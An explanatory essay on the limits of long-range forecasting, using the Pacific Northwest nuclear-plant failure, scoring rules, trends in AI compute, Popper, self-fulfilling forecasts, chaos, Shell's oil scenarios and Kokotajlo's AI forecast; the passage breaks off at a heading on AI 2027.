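# Why long-range forecasts of socio-technical systems fail, and whether trends in computation forecast better than narratives

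## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

A long-range forecast is a claim about the world ten or more years ahead that is precise enough to check later. Governments, companies and researchers rely on such forecasts when they decide what to build, fund or regulate. Many of the forecasts concern socio-technical systems, such as an electricity grid or the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, whose behaviour depends on both a technology and the people, firms and institutions that build, use and regulate it. Forecasters of these systems have a poor record, and writers disagree about the remedy. Some hold that nobody can forecast such systems over decades. Others trust carefully reasoned stories, people who have trained themselves to estimate probabilities, or measured trends. For AI, the favoured trend is the growth of computation, which is the number of arithmetic operations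 that computers perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

### A worked case: electricity in the Pacific Northwest

In the late 1960s the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams, and more than 100 utilities planned how to meet the region's demand for electricity up to 1990. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983), the utilities expected consumption to keep growing at its historical 7 percent a year through the 1970s. By 1974 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities, had set out to build five nuclear plants. Delays helped push their total cost from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982. Bonneville's average wholesale price rose fourfold between 1979 and 1983, and retail prices nearly doubled. Growth in consumption slowed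 to 4 percent a year, and by 1983 forecasters expected only 2 percent a year for 1980 to 2000. The consortium cancelled two of the plants in January 1982 and defaulted on $2.25 billion of their bonds in 1983.

Prices, which the bank treats as the main cause, cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonneville's steepest price increases began only in December 1979. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which Congress created in 1980 to oversee the region's power planning, describes several other factors in its history of the affair. Households and cities began conserving energy. In 1981, voters passed an initiative that required a public vote on financing for large power plants. In 1983, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to sign the contracts for the two cancelled plants. The Congressional Research Service (1984) also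 reported that rising costs and falling demand had strained the finances of many utilities across the country since the late 1970s.

In the Northwest, the forecast affected the system it described, whereas an astronomer's forecast of Mars's position in 2040 does not affect where Mars will be. The utilities built plants because of the forecast, the plants raised prices, and customers, voters and judges reacted to both. Some of the forecasting was also circular. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities. The utilities passed these to their trade group, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville.

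A better forecast was possible at the time. In 1976 a study for the city of Seattle predicted that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive, and the city council declined to join the two plants that the consortium later cancelled. The regional forecasters had assumed that customers would keep buying as much electricity at higher prices. Their forecast therefore failed partly because it left out the price response, which is ordinary economics, and partly because of a chain of votes and court rulings that would have been much harder to foresee.

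### Kinds of statement, and ways of making them

A prediction is a claim about what will actually happen. For example, in 1974 the utilities' trade group forecast that the region would need an average of 19,199 megawatts in 1981–82, according to the magazine Financial History. We can check that forecast against metered electricity use.

A projection is conditional on its assumptions. "If consumption grows by 7 percent a year, it will double in about ten years" is correct arithmetic however fast consumption actually grows. Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions because their models depend on assumptions about future emissions. The World Bank's climate glossary notes that a projection becomes a prediction once someone labels it "most likely". The Northwest utilities treated the 7 percent projection as a prediction when they committed money to it.

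A scenario is looser still. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines it as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A planner can use a scenario to test whether a power system would survive a recession, and the scenario is not refuted if no recession comes. An author who offers only projections and scenarios therefore cannot be scored, because events cannot contradict the text, even if readers firmly take it as a prediction.

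Forecasters arrive at predictions in four main ways:

- A narrative forecast is a connected sequence of events, each leading to the next. Bonneville's administrator gave one in 1966: demand would grow, the region would run out of good dam sites by 1975, and large thermal plants would fill the gap cheaply.
- Trained judgement relies on people who practise attaching probabilities to precise questions, usually starting from how often similar events have happened before, and who learn from their scores.
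- Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future by a stated rule, most often constant percentage growth.
- Extrapolation of computation applies that rule to computing, and then treats computing as a guide to something else, such as what AI systems will be able to do or how they will affect the economy.

The last method assumes that computation will grow as expected and that its growth predicts the outcomes being forecast. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

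### Three quantities that all go by the name of computing power

Transistor count is the number of switching elements on a chip. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that this count doubles about every two years. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from Moore's colleague David House, who was estimating how long chip performance takes to double.

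Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, estimates it by adding up the rated speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, it grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. The estimate also depends on who supplies the chips, because Epoch values Nvidia's chips at their selling price but Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Price-performance would therefore rise if spending moved from Nvidia to Google, even without any advance in engineering.

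Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is much faster than chips improve, because developers have also run more chips at once and trained for longer. Epoch reports that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold gain in price-performance gives about 5.2, which roughly matches the observed growth in compute. Although the figures cover different periods, the match suggests that most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets.

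The three quantities can therefore diverge. A cut in investment would immediately slow the growth of training compute but would not change the transistor count of the next chip. Training time is also limited. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, at greater expense.

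Transistor count and rated speed diverge even in a single chip. Rubin, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, has about 62 percent more transistors than the earlier Blackwell GB300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. For arithmetic on four-bit numbers, which are very short, Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), against up to 10 for Blackwell, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Lockwood lists the same chip at 35,000 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) on four-bit numbers and 33 on the 64-bit numbers common in scientific work, a difference of about a thousandfold. A forecast of "computer speed" therefore has to specify the number format.

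Three further terms connect training compute to what a model can do. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. For example, using ten times the operations with methods three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. The task horizon measures results by the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

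### Scoring probabilities

Weather forecasters faced the scoring problem early, because they issue many forecasts and learn the outcome the next day. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now the standard measure. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Take two forecasts:

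- Probability 0.9, and the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Probability 0.3, and the event does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average squared error is 0.05. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.9 and is wrong scores 0.81 on that question, so false confidence makes the score much worse.

Squaring the error also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*. Her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she gets the best expected score by announcing *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term reflects her uncertainty about the event, which remains whatever she announces.

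A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill. In Brier's illustration, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it counts both "rain" and "no rain". It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a person with no skill who said "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. The forecasts' lower score is evidence of skill. For a measured series, the usual baselines are "no change" and "the past rate continues". The Northwest utilities' forecast was itself the baseline, so it could not have shown skill by this standard even if it had been accurate.

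Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events she calls 70 percent likely happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that rain was more common when forecasters gave it a higher probability, but that they were badly overconfident. When they said 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as her forecast every day may have excellent calibration, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

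Long-range forecasts are hard to score this way because calibration requires many resolved forecasts, and a person who makes ten-year forecasts gets few rounds of feedback in a career.

### Scoring curves

Forecasts of growing quantities need a different measure, the error on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 200 is 100 percent too high and a forecast of 50 is 50 percent too low, but both are wrong by a factor of two, so their logarithmic errors are equal in size. The scale also suits errors that compound, since a small mistake in a constant growth rate adds the same amount to the logarithmic error each year.

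If Northwest electricity is forecast to grow 7 percent a year but grows 4 percent, the forecast is about 1.3 times too high after ten years. Computing grows faster, and the gaps between forecasts are much larger. Epoch's 90 percent interval for the growth of training compute runs from fourfold to sixfold a year, and over ten years the two ends differ by a factor of about 58. For price-performance, the ends of the interval (36 and 66 percent a year) differ by a factor of about 7 over the same period. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the past growth rate, not the possibility of a trend break, which is a lasting change in that rate.

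A factor-of-two error also represents a different amount of time in different series. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so the error puts a forecast less than half a year early or late. For electricity demand growing at 7 percent a year, it puts the forecast ten years early or late. How much error is tolerable also depends on the decision. In 1977 the Northwest trade group cut its forecast for 1981–82 from 19,199 to 17,789 megawatts. The correction is small on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.08, but the difference of 1,410 megawatts exceeds the 1,250-megawatt capacity of the consortium's Plant 1.

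### Why the old record is hard to read

These tools should make it possible to collect old long-range forecasts, score them, and see which methods worked. Muehlhauser (2019) tried to do this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He looked at the few existing studies that had scored large collections of past forecasts, and commissioned another, but found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

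Vague wording was the most basic obstacle to scoring forecasts. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up 55 percent from 4.1 billion in 1975, and anyone can check that against census data. But nobody can score the 1964 forecast that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," because it didn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. A threshold on the Brier score would have made the claim possible to check.

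Even precisely worded forecasts were sometimes hard to score because the outcome data were missing. The checkers consulted two sources for a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but neither had figures for exactly that year. Muehlhauser adds that an agency may stop measuring a variable reliably before the forecast comes due. Forecasts of computing speed could have a similar problem, because the industry often changes the number format in which it quotes speed.

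Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words such as "likely" that people interpret very differently. Without knowing how confident a forecaster was, it is hard to judge a record of 50 percent correct, which would be reasonable if the forecaster had claimed 50 percent confidence but poor if the claim was 90 percent. Baselines were usually missing too, so Muehlhauser could not tell whether a forecaster with many successes had been skilful or had picked easy questions. Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear. As far as he could find, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the results. When one group did better than another, the studies rarely had a design that could isolate the cause, such as random assignment to methods.

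Muehlhauser finds the record too poor to settle whether long-range forecasting fails, and he complains that both optimists and pessimists mostly argue from hand-picked examples. Extrapolated trends are also easier to score than narratives, because they come with a number and a date that can be checked. A narrative often has neither, and a vague one may survive for decades because nobody can say what would count against it. Any comparison that includes only checkable forecasts will therefore leave out most of the vague narratives, and with them a good deal of what people relied on.

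The closest thing to an exception he found was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions with forecast ranges (the time between a forecast and the date it refers to) of up to 25 years. When Tetlock published his first results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

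## The view that long-range forecasting cannot work

The record of old forecasts is poor, but some philosophers and social scientists think they can show without it that long-range forecasts must fail. The most famous attempt is in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) by the philosopher Karl Popper. He used "historicism" for the belief that scientific laws allow people to predict the course of history. A leading example was Marxism, which held that, under economic laws, capitalism would collapse and socialism would replace it.

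### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper had the book's main arguments by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a fruitless method. In his 1957 preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted it for "strictly logical reasons". The core of the refutation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
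2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper argued that future knowledge is unpredictable because anyone who predicted it would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. For example, someone who predicted the theory of general relativity in 1900 would have had to state the theory, and so would have discovered it fifteen years early. "Knowledge" here means roughly what people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines, according to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay that rejects the argument.

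Knowledge plainly influences history as a whole, but it influences some quantities much more than others. Few of the events that made the Northwest's electricity forecast wrong, such as price rises and court rulings, involved new science. A planner in 1970 who knew every scientific discovery of the next thirteen years would probably not have forecast demand much better.

The claim that nobody can predict future knowledge holds only for the content of that knowledge. A Mises Wire essay points out that Popper in effect defines future knowledge as what we do not yet know, so it is trivially true that we do not know it. The essay compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will not know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know answers they do not know. That reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions the class cannot answer.

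Under the definition, someone can still predict that a discovery will happen, or what its effect will be. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. An analyst can likewise forecast, without contradicting herself, that batteries will cost half as much in ten years, even if she does not know which chemistry or factory process will halve the cost. She might reason that the cost has halved before, through improvements that nobody had described in advance, though her forecast may still be wrong.

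Popper's argument still holds as an empirical claim. Past generations failed to anticipate much of what later ones discovered, as Mises Wire concedes, and this will probably continue. How much this matters depends on the forecast. Forecasting which material will replace silicon in computer chips means forecasting a particular discovery. The cost of computing also depends on discoveries, but several different ones might produce the same fall in cost.

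Even if both premises were true, people who cannot foresee every important development may still foresee some, so the conclusion would be narrower than it sounds. Popper accepted this in his preface, where he limits the argument to historical developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and allows that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

Another of Popper's arguments applies more directly to trend extrapolation. In a passage reproduced on the blog Farnam Street, he writes that observing one unique process cannot reveal a law or help anyone foresee how the process will develop. Someone who watches only one caterpillar, however carefully, cannot foresee that it will become a butterfly. Human history is also a single process, so a long upward trend in it may end in a change that no one could foresee by studying the trend. A biologist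 who has seen other caterpillars can predict the butterfly, however, and many quantities have similar precedents. The falling cost of solar panels is one of many cost curves, and a forecaster can check how often the others kept falling. Popper's objection is therefore strong against forecasts about humanity as a whole and weaker against forecasts of a quantity with many precedents. How strongly it applies to AI is disputed, because people disagree about which earlier technologies resemble AI.

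### Forecasts that change what they describe

The Northwest's electricity forecast helped make itself false. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false account of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because a rumour of insolvency makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote he named its counterpart the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Popper called this kind of feedback the "Oedipus effect", according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology.

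This feedback also makes forecast scores misleading. Someone who announced a 90 percent probability that the Last National Bank would fail would earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton observes that such a prophet will cite events as proof that he was right all along. A self-defeating forecast gets a bad score, as when an analyst correctly sees a shortage coming and persuades people to prevent it.

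The economist Oskar Morgenstern drew a stronger conclusion in his 1928 thesis. He argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it fail, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster can try to allow for the public's reaction, but publishing the corrected forecast changes that reaction, which calls for another correction, apparently without end.

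### How a published forecast can still be right

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that the corrections can end. The economist Herbert Simon published a similar result about election polls the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the Grunberg–Modigliani model as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published forecast, *p* is the outcome, and *R* describes how people's reaction to the forecast affects that outcome. A correct public forecast is a value of *P* for which *R*(*P*) = *P*.

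Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, and the larger harvest then lowers the price. The price, in dollars per tonne, is 150 minus half the price they expect. Without a forecast, they expect last year's price of 120, so the price will be 90. A forecaster can predict this correctly if she keeps her forecast private. But if she publishes 90 and the farmers believe her, they plant less and the price is 105. Publishing 105 would give 97.5, and publishing 97.5 would give 101.25, with each result closer to 100. If she publishes 100, the price is 150 − 50 = 100, so her forecast is correct even though every farmer acted on it.

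Mathematicians call 100 a fixed point. To see why one must exist, suppose that forecasts and prices both lie between 0 and 150. If the forecaster publishes 0, the price cannot be lower than the forecast, and if she publishes 150, it cannot be higher. If the price responds continuously, without jumping when the forecast changes slightly, it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range. Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this reasoning to several variables.

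Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If the farmers give equal weight to the forecast and last year's price, the correct public forecast falls from 100 to 96. If the forecaster publishes 100 anyway, the price will be 95.

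Uncertainty about the reaction creates a further problem, which *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses for forecasts that a policymaker uses. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will respond, she can correct for it in full and her forecast is unbiased. If she does not know, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is generally biased. The wheat market shows why. Suppose that the price is equally likely to be 150, because farmers ignore the forecast, or 150 minus the whole forecast, because they overreact:

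- If she publishes 100, the price will be 150 or 50. The average is 100, so the forecast is unbiased, but she misses by 50 either way and the average squared error is 2,500.
- If she publishes 90, the price will be 150 or 60. The average is 105, so the forecast is too low by 15 on average, but the average squared error falls to 2,250.

Real reactions can also jump, since a parliament either passes a law or does not. Suppose the government buys grain whenever the forecast price is below 100, which raises the price to 120, and otherwise stays out, which leaves the price at 80. No single forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 100 will be too low and any forecast of 100 or more will be too high.

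Perdomo proves that a forecaster can remain calibrated even here if she chooses her forecast partly at random. She could publish 99.99 half the time and 100 the other half. The average price would then be 100, almost the same as the average forecast. But each forecast would miss by about 20, and a reader who treated 99.99 and 100 as the same number would learn nothing about which price to expect. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass a wide range of calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. His method also relies on repeated trials, and his bound on the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. That may suit a hospital forecasting heart disease in thousands of patients, but ten-year forecasts for a single economy offer few trials.

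Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit in a model of an economy where people trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. So although Grunberg and Modigliani refuted the claim that publishing a forecast always makes it wrong, they did not show that a forecaster can always publish a correct one.

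The danger is greatest for quantities that the forecast's readers can quickly change, such as share prices, election turnout and investment. It also depends on how strong the reaction is. If the wheat price fell by only a twentieth of what farmers expected, instead of half, publishing the private forecast would make it wrong by just 1.2. Forecasts have almost no effect on the number of people who will be over 70 in 2046. Sometimes the reaction makes a forecast more accurate. Palacio-Vera finds that when people copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it. Moore's law may have worked in a similar way, since chip makers used it as a shared target.

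### Regularities that depend on policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the statistical models governments used to choose policies. Past data show how people behaved under the policies they expected at the time. If policy changes, people's expectations change too, and the relationships economists measured may change as a result.

When a tax credit for buying machinery is temporary, firms bring their purchases forward to claim it before it ends. An economist who accurately measures their response in those years may still wrongly predict a similar boom from a permanent credit, which gives firms no reason to hurry. This error arises even if nobody publishes the forecast, because the change in policy alone alters behaviour.

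The Northwest's 7 percent trend had a similar weakness. It described customers who had long paid low prices for hydroelectric power, and the planners extended it into a period of expensive nuclear plants.

Lucas's critique applies most directly to advice of the form "if the government does this, that will follow". It matters much less while policy stays the same, but a forecaster looking ten or more years ahead can seldom assume that it will. Lucas's remedy was to build models from people's preferences and the technology available to them, which he expected to survive a change of policy. Physical and mathematical relationships, such as the number of operations a given algorithm needs, do not depend on policy either. The growth of training compute is more sensitive to policy, because a tax or a legal cap could change how much firms spend.

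### Small causes with large effects

In chaotic systems, a tiny difference in the starting conditions grows until it determines the outcome. Weather is the standard example. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that tiny input errors throw off computer simulations of the weather within weeks.

If an error in temperature doubles every two days, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to a full degree in about 20 days. Measuring ten times more precisely delays this by only 3.3 doublings, or less than a week. No realistic improvement in instruments would extend the forecast range to ten years.

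Averages can remain predictable even in a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on 7 July 2046, but July there will be warmer than January because of the Earth's tilt. Chaos rules out forecasting details and dates, such as the day of a stock market crash, but an average may still be predictable if something keeps it stable. Sceptics can fairly reply that few influences on societies are as dependable as the Earth's tilt.

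Path dependence is the tendency of early accidents to shape what follows. A simple model called Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The balls can stand for customers choosing between two rival technologies, where each customer is more likely to choose the one more people already use. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

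Forecasting the winner at the start is therefore guesswork. After 1,000 draws, however, the share rarely moves by more than a few percentage points, so path dependence makes late forecasts easier. The total number of balls is predictable throughout, because it grows by one with each draw whichever colour wins. Total sales of a technology may likewise be easier to forecast than the winning design. But in real markets the winning design can affect total sales, since customers may settle on a poor design and buy less of it.

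### The radical sceptics and the moderate reply

According to Tetlock and colleagues, some writers, including the former options trader Nassim Taleb, have concluded that path dependence and sensitivity to starting conditions together make long-range forecasting impossible. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb argues that rare, unexpected events drive much of history and that past data give little warning of them. His example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days, so that it has the most evidence of the farmer's kindness just before he kills it.

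The economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a more basic objection in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that for many important questions nobody can list the possible outcomes, so a forecaster has nothing to assign probabilities to. Nobody in 1900 could have estimated the probability that the internet would take advertising from newspapers, because nobody could have thought of the question. Good Brier scores do not answer this objection, since they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask.

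For those questions, though, a forecaster does not need to list every possible cause. A planner in 1970 could have given a probability that electricity demand in 1990 would exceed some level, and that probability would have covered every cause of high demand, including ones she had not imagined. The difficulty would have been choosing the probability, and Taleb's warning still applies to that choice because the data may contain no example of the shock that matters. Taleb distinguishes quantities that a single event can dominate, such as deaths in war, from those that it cannot, such as average height. His warning is much more serious for the first kind.

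Tetlock and colleagues contrast the radical sceptics with "moderate meliorists", who accept that predictability falls with time but expect it to fall faster for some variables than for others. Nobody could be expected to name the president of the United States 25 years ahead, but forecasters have a better chance with national borders and the list of nuclear powers because these change slowly.

The speed of change strongly affects whether a long-range forecast of "no change" will be correct. If a change has the same probability *f* each year, independently of other years, the probability of at least one change in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. At 1 percent a year, the probability of a change within 25 years is 22 percent, so a forecast of "no change" is still probably correct. At 20 percent a year, the probability rises to 99.6 percent.

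Sceptics can object that slow variables make forecasting look easier than it is. Tetlock and colleagues concede that it was easy to see that North Korea was more likely than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons. A fair test must therefore check whether forecasters can beat a simple baseline, and they ran one on expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997.

The sceptics are right that there are limits to forecasting particular inventions and how people will react to events. But their arguments do not rule out forecasting aggregates, such as the average cost of computing, because surprises in the parts can cancel out. If 100 equal and independent contributions are each uncertain by 10 percent, their average is uncertain by only about 1 percent. Surprises do not cancel out when the parts share a cause. Northwest electricity demand was an aggregate of many households and firms, but higher prices affected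 all of them at once. And when one part dominates, the aggregate can be nearly as hard to forecast as that part. The price-performance of AI chips, for example, began to grow much faster when buyers moved to a single new generation of Nvidia chips.

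## The case for forecasting by narrative

People who forecast by narrative start from the connections between the parts of a system. A curve of electricity demand leaves out utility boards, voters and judges, so extending it cannot show what happens when the boards commit to expensive plants and the voters get the bill. The writer of a narrative has to decide who acts, what they want and how others respond. She can describe two trends that interfere with each other, a turning point, or a political reaction to a technology.

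Writing the story also makes a forecaster check that the events fit together. A planner in 1970 who wrote out the next fifteen years would have reached a year in which prices doubled and customers still bought 7 percent more electricity than the year before, and she might have noticed that this was implausible. Herman Kahn popularized scenario writing among planners partly for this reason, and he and Anthony Wiener filled *The Year 2000* (1967) with such stories. But the check covers only the events the author thinks of. In 1966, Bonneville's administrator told a coherent story that left out how customers would respond to price.

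### Shell's oil scenarios

The classic success of the method comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Around 1970, the oil industry planned on the assumption that demand would keep rising steadily, as it had since the Second World War. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in London, explains in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that his team instead looked at the market from the position of each government that sold oil. Iran had a large population and could spend whatever it earned, but Saudi Arabia, with its small population, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend and so had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Yet the industry's forecasters assumed that such countries would keep pumping more.

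In 1972 Wack's team presented Shell's top managers with several scenarios, some of which included a supply crisis. The team also listed what would have to happen for the smooth growth that most managers expected. Companies would have to find large reserves in one region after another, producing countries would have to run down their oil to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. The team called this the "three-miracle" scenario. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output during a war with Israel, and by January 1974 the price of Gulf crude had roughly quadrupled.

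Wack had not predicted the war. Peter Schwartz, who later headed the same team, writes in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that the planners expected an oil price rise before 1975, when the existing price agreements were due for renegotiation. Wack compared this reasoning to seeing heavy rain on the upper Ganges and knowing that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. The planners similarly inferred the price rise from the incentives of the producing countries.

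Wack meant the scenarios to prepare managers, not to state probabilities. He wanted them to change their picture of the oil market, so that they would recognise a crisis early and have already thought about what to do. By that standard, a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. But it is hard to tell how much the scenarios improved Shell's decisions, since the best-known accounts come from Shell's own planners.

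### Why detail makes a story convincing and less probable

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how forecasters respond to stories by questioning 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports the results. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent in the first group and 0.47 percent in the second.

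Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. In the paper's best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85 percent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". Critics object that many people read the plain "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the answer reasonable. That objection does not apply to the Istanbul result, because each analyst saw only one version of the question.

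A long story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a narrative has ten steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Even at 90 percent a step, it is only 35 percent. But a reader who finds every step likely will tend to find the whole story likely too.

Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this criticism to energy forecasting in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). Their main target was a set of emissions scenarios that the IPCC had published in 2000, built on four detailed storylines without probabilities. Morgan and Keith argued that a detailed storyline seems more probable than it is, and also makes it harder for readers to imagine other routes to the same outcome. If emissions could double by twenty separate routes, each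 with a 2 percent chance, the chance of doubling is 40 percent, but a storyline describes only one route. Readers may overrate that route and, if they reject it, underrate the chance of doubling. Morgan and Keith preferred simpler methods that put probabilities on ranges of the quantity being forecast, which matters more to someone designing a climate policy than the route to it.

### Correlated steps and slow clocks

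Defenders of narrative can answer that the steps of a good story are not independent. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI progress is fast and a 25 percent chance that it is slow. Each of ten steps has a 98 percent chance of happening if progress is fast and a 26 percent chance if it is slow, which gives each step an 80 percent chance overall. The chance of all ten is then about 61 percent, compared with about 11 percent if the steps were independent, because the steps tend to happen together. Correlation can raise the figure to 80 percent at most, since a story cannot be more probable than its least probable step.

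This answer works only if 80 percent is the probability of each step considered on its own. Many authors write a story in order, asking at each point what is likely to happen next given everything so far. If each step has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, those probabilities already include the correlation, and the chance of the whole story is still 11 percent.

A better defence is to grade a narrative on its direction and pace, rather than on whether every detail comes true. Suppose a story has ten steps in sequence, each of which takes one year with 80 percent probability and three years otherwise. An author who always picks the most likely outcome will predict that the sequence takes ten years. It has an 11 percent chance of keeping to that schedule, and on average it takes 14 years. In that average case, her story would have the right events in the right order, but they would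 happen at about 71 percent of the predicted pace. The example also suggests that such stories will usually predict events too early, because delays add up and no step finishes ahead of schedule to offset them.

Grading by pace is lenient, though, because almost any movement in the predicted direction gives a positive score. The grader also needs to say in advance what would show that the story was wrong and not merely early.

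### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on the forum LessWrong. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the previous ones had happened as he described. He expected companies to turn language models into popular chatbots and to improve the models' performance by having them work through problems in steps. According to the AI 2027 website, which Kokotajlo helped write, he foresaw this step-by-step reasoning, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on AI chip exports.

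He predicted some advances too late. He expected an AI system to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, which ranked in the top 10 percent of players in an online league. His political forecasts were less accurate than his technical ones. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, and no division that clear has appeared.

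In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded each prediction for 2022 to 2024 and judged more of them right than wrong. That is impressive for the period, but the grades are one reader's judgments, the predictions didn't include probabilities, and there was no baseline forecast to compare them with.

### AI 2027 and its grades

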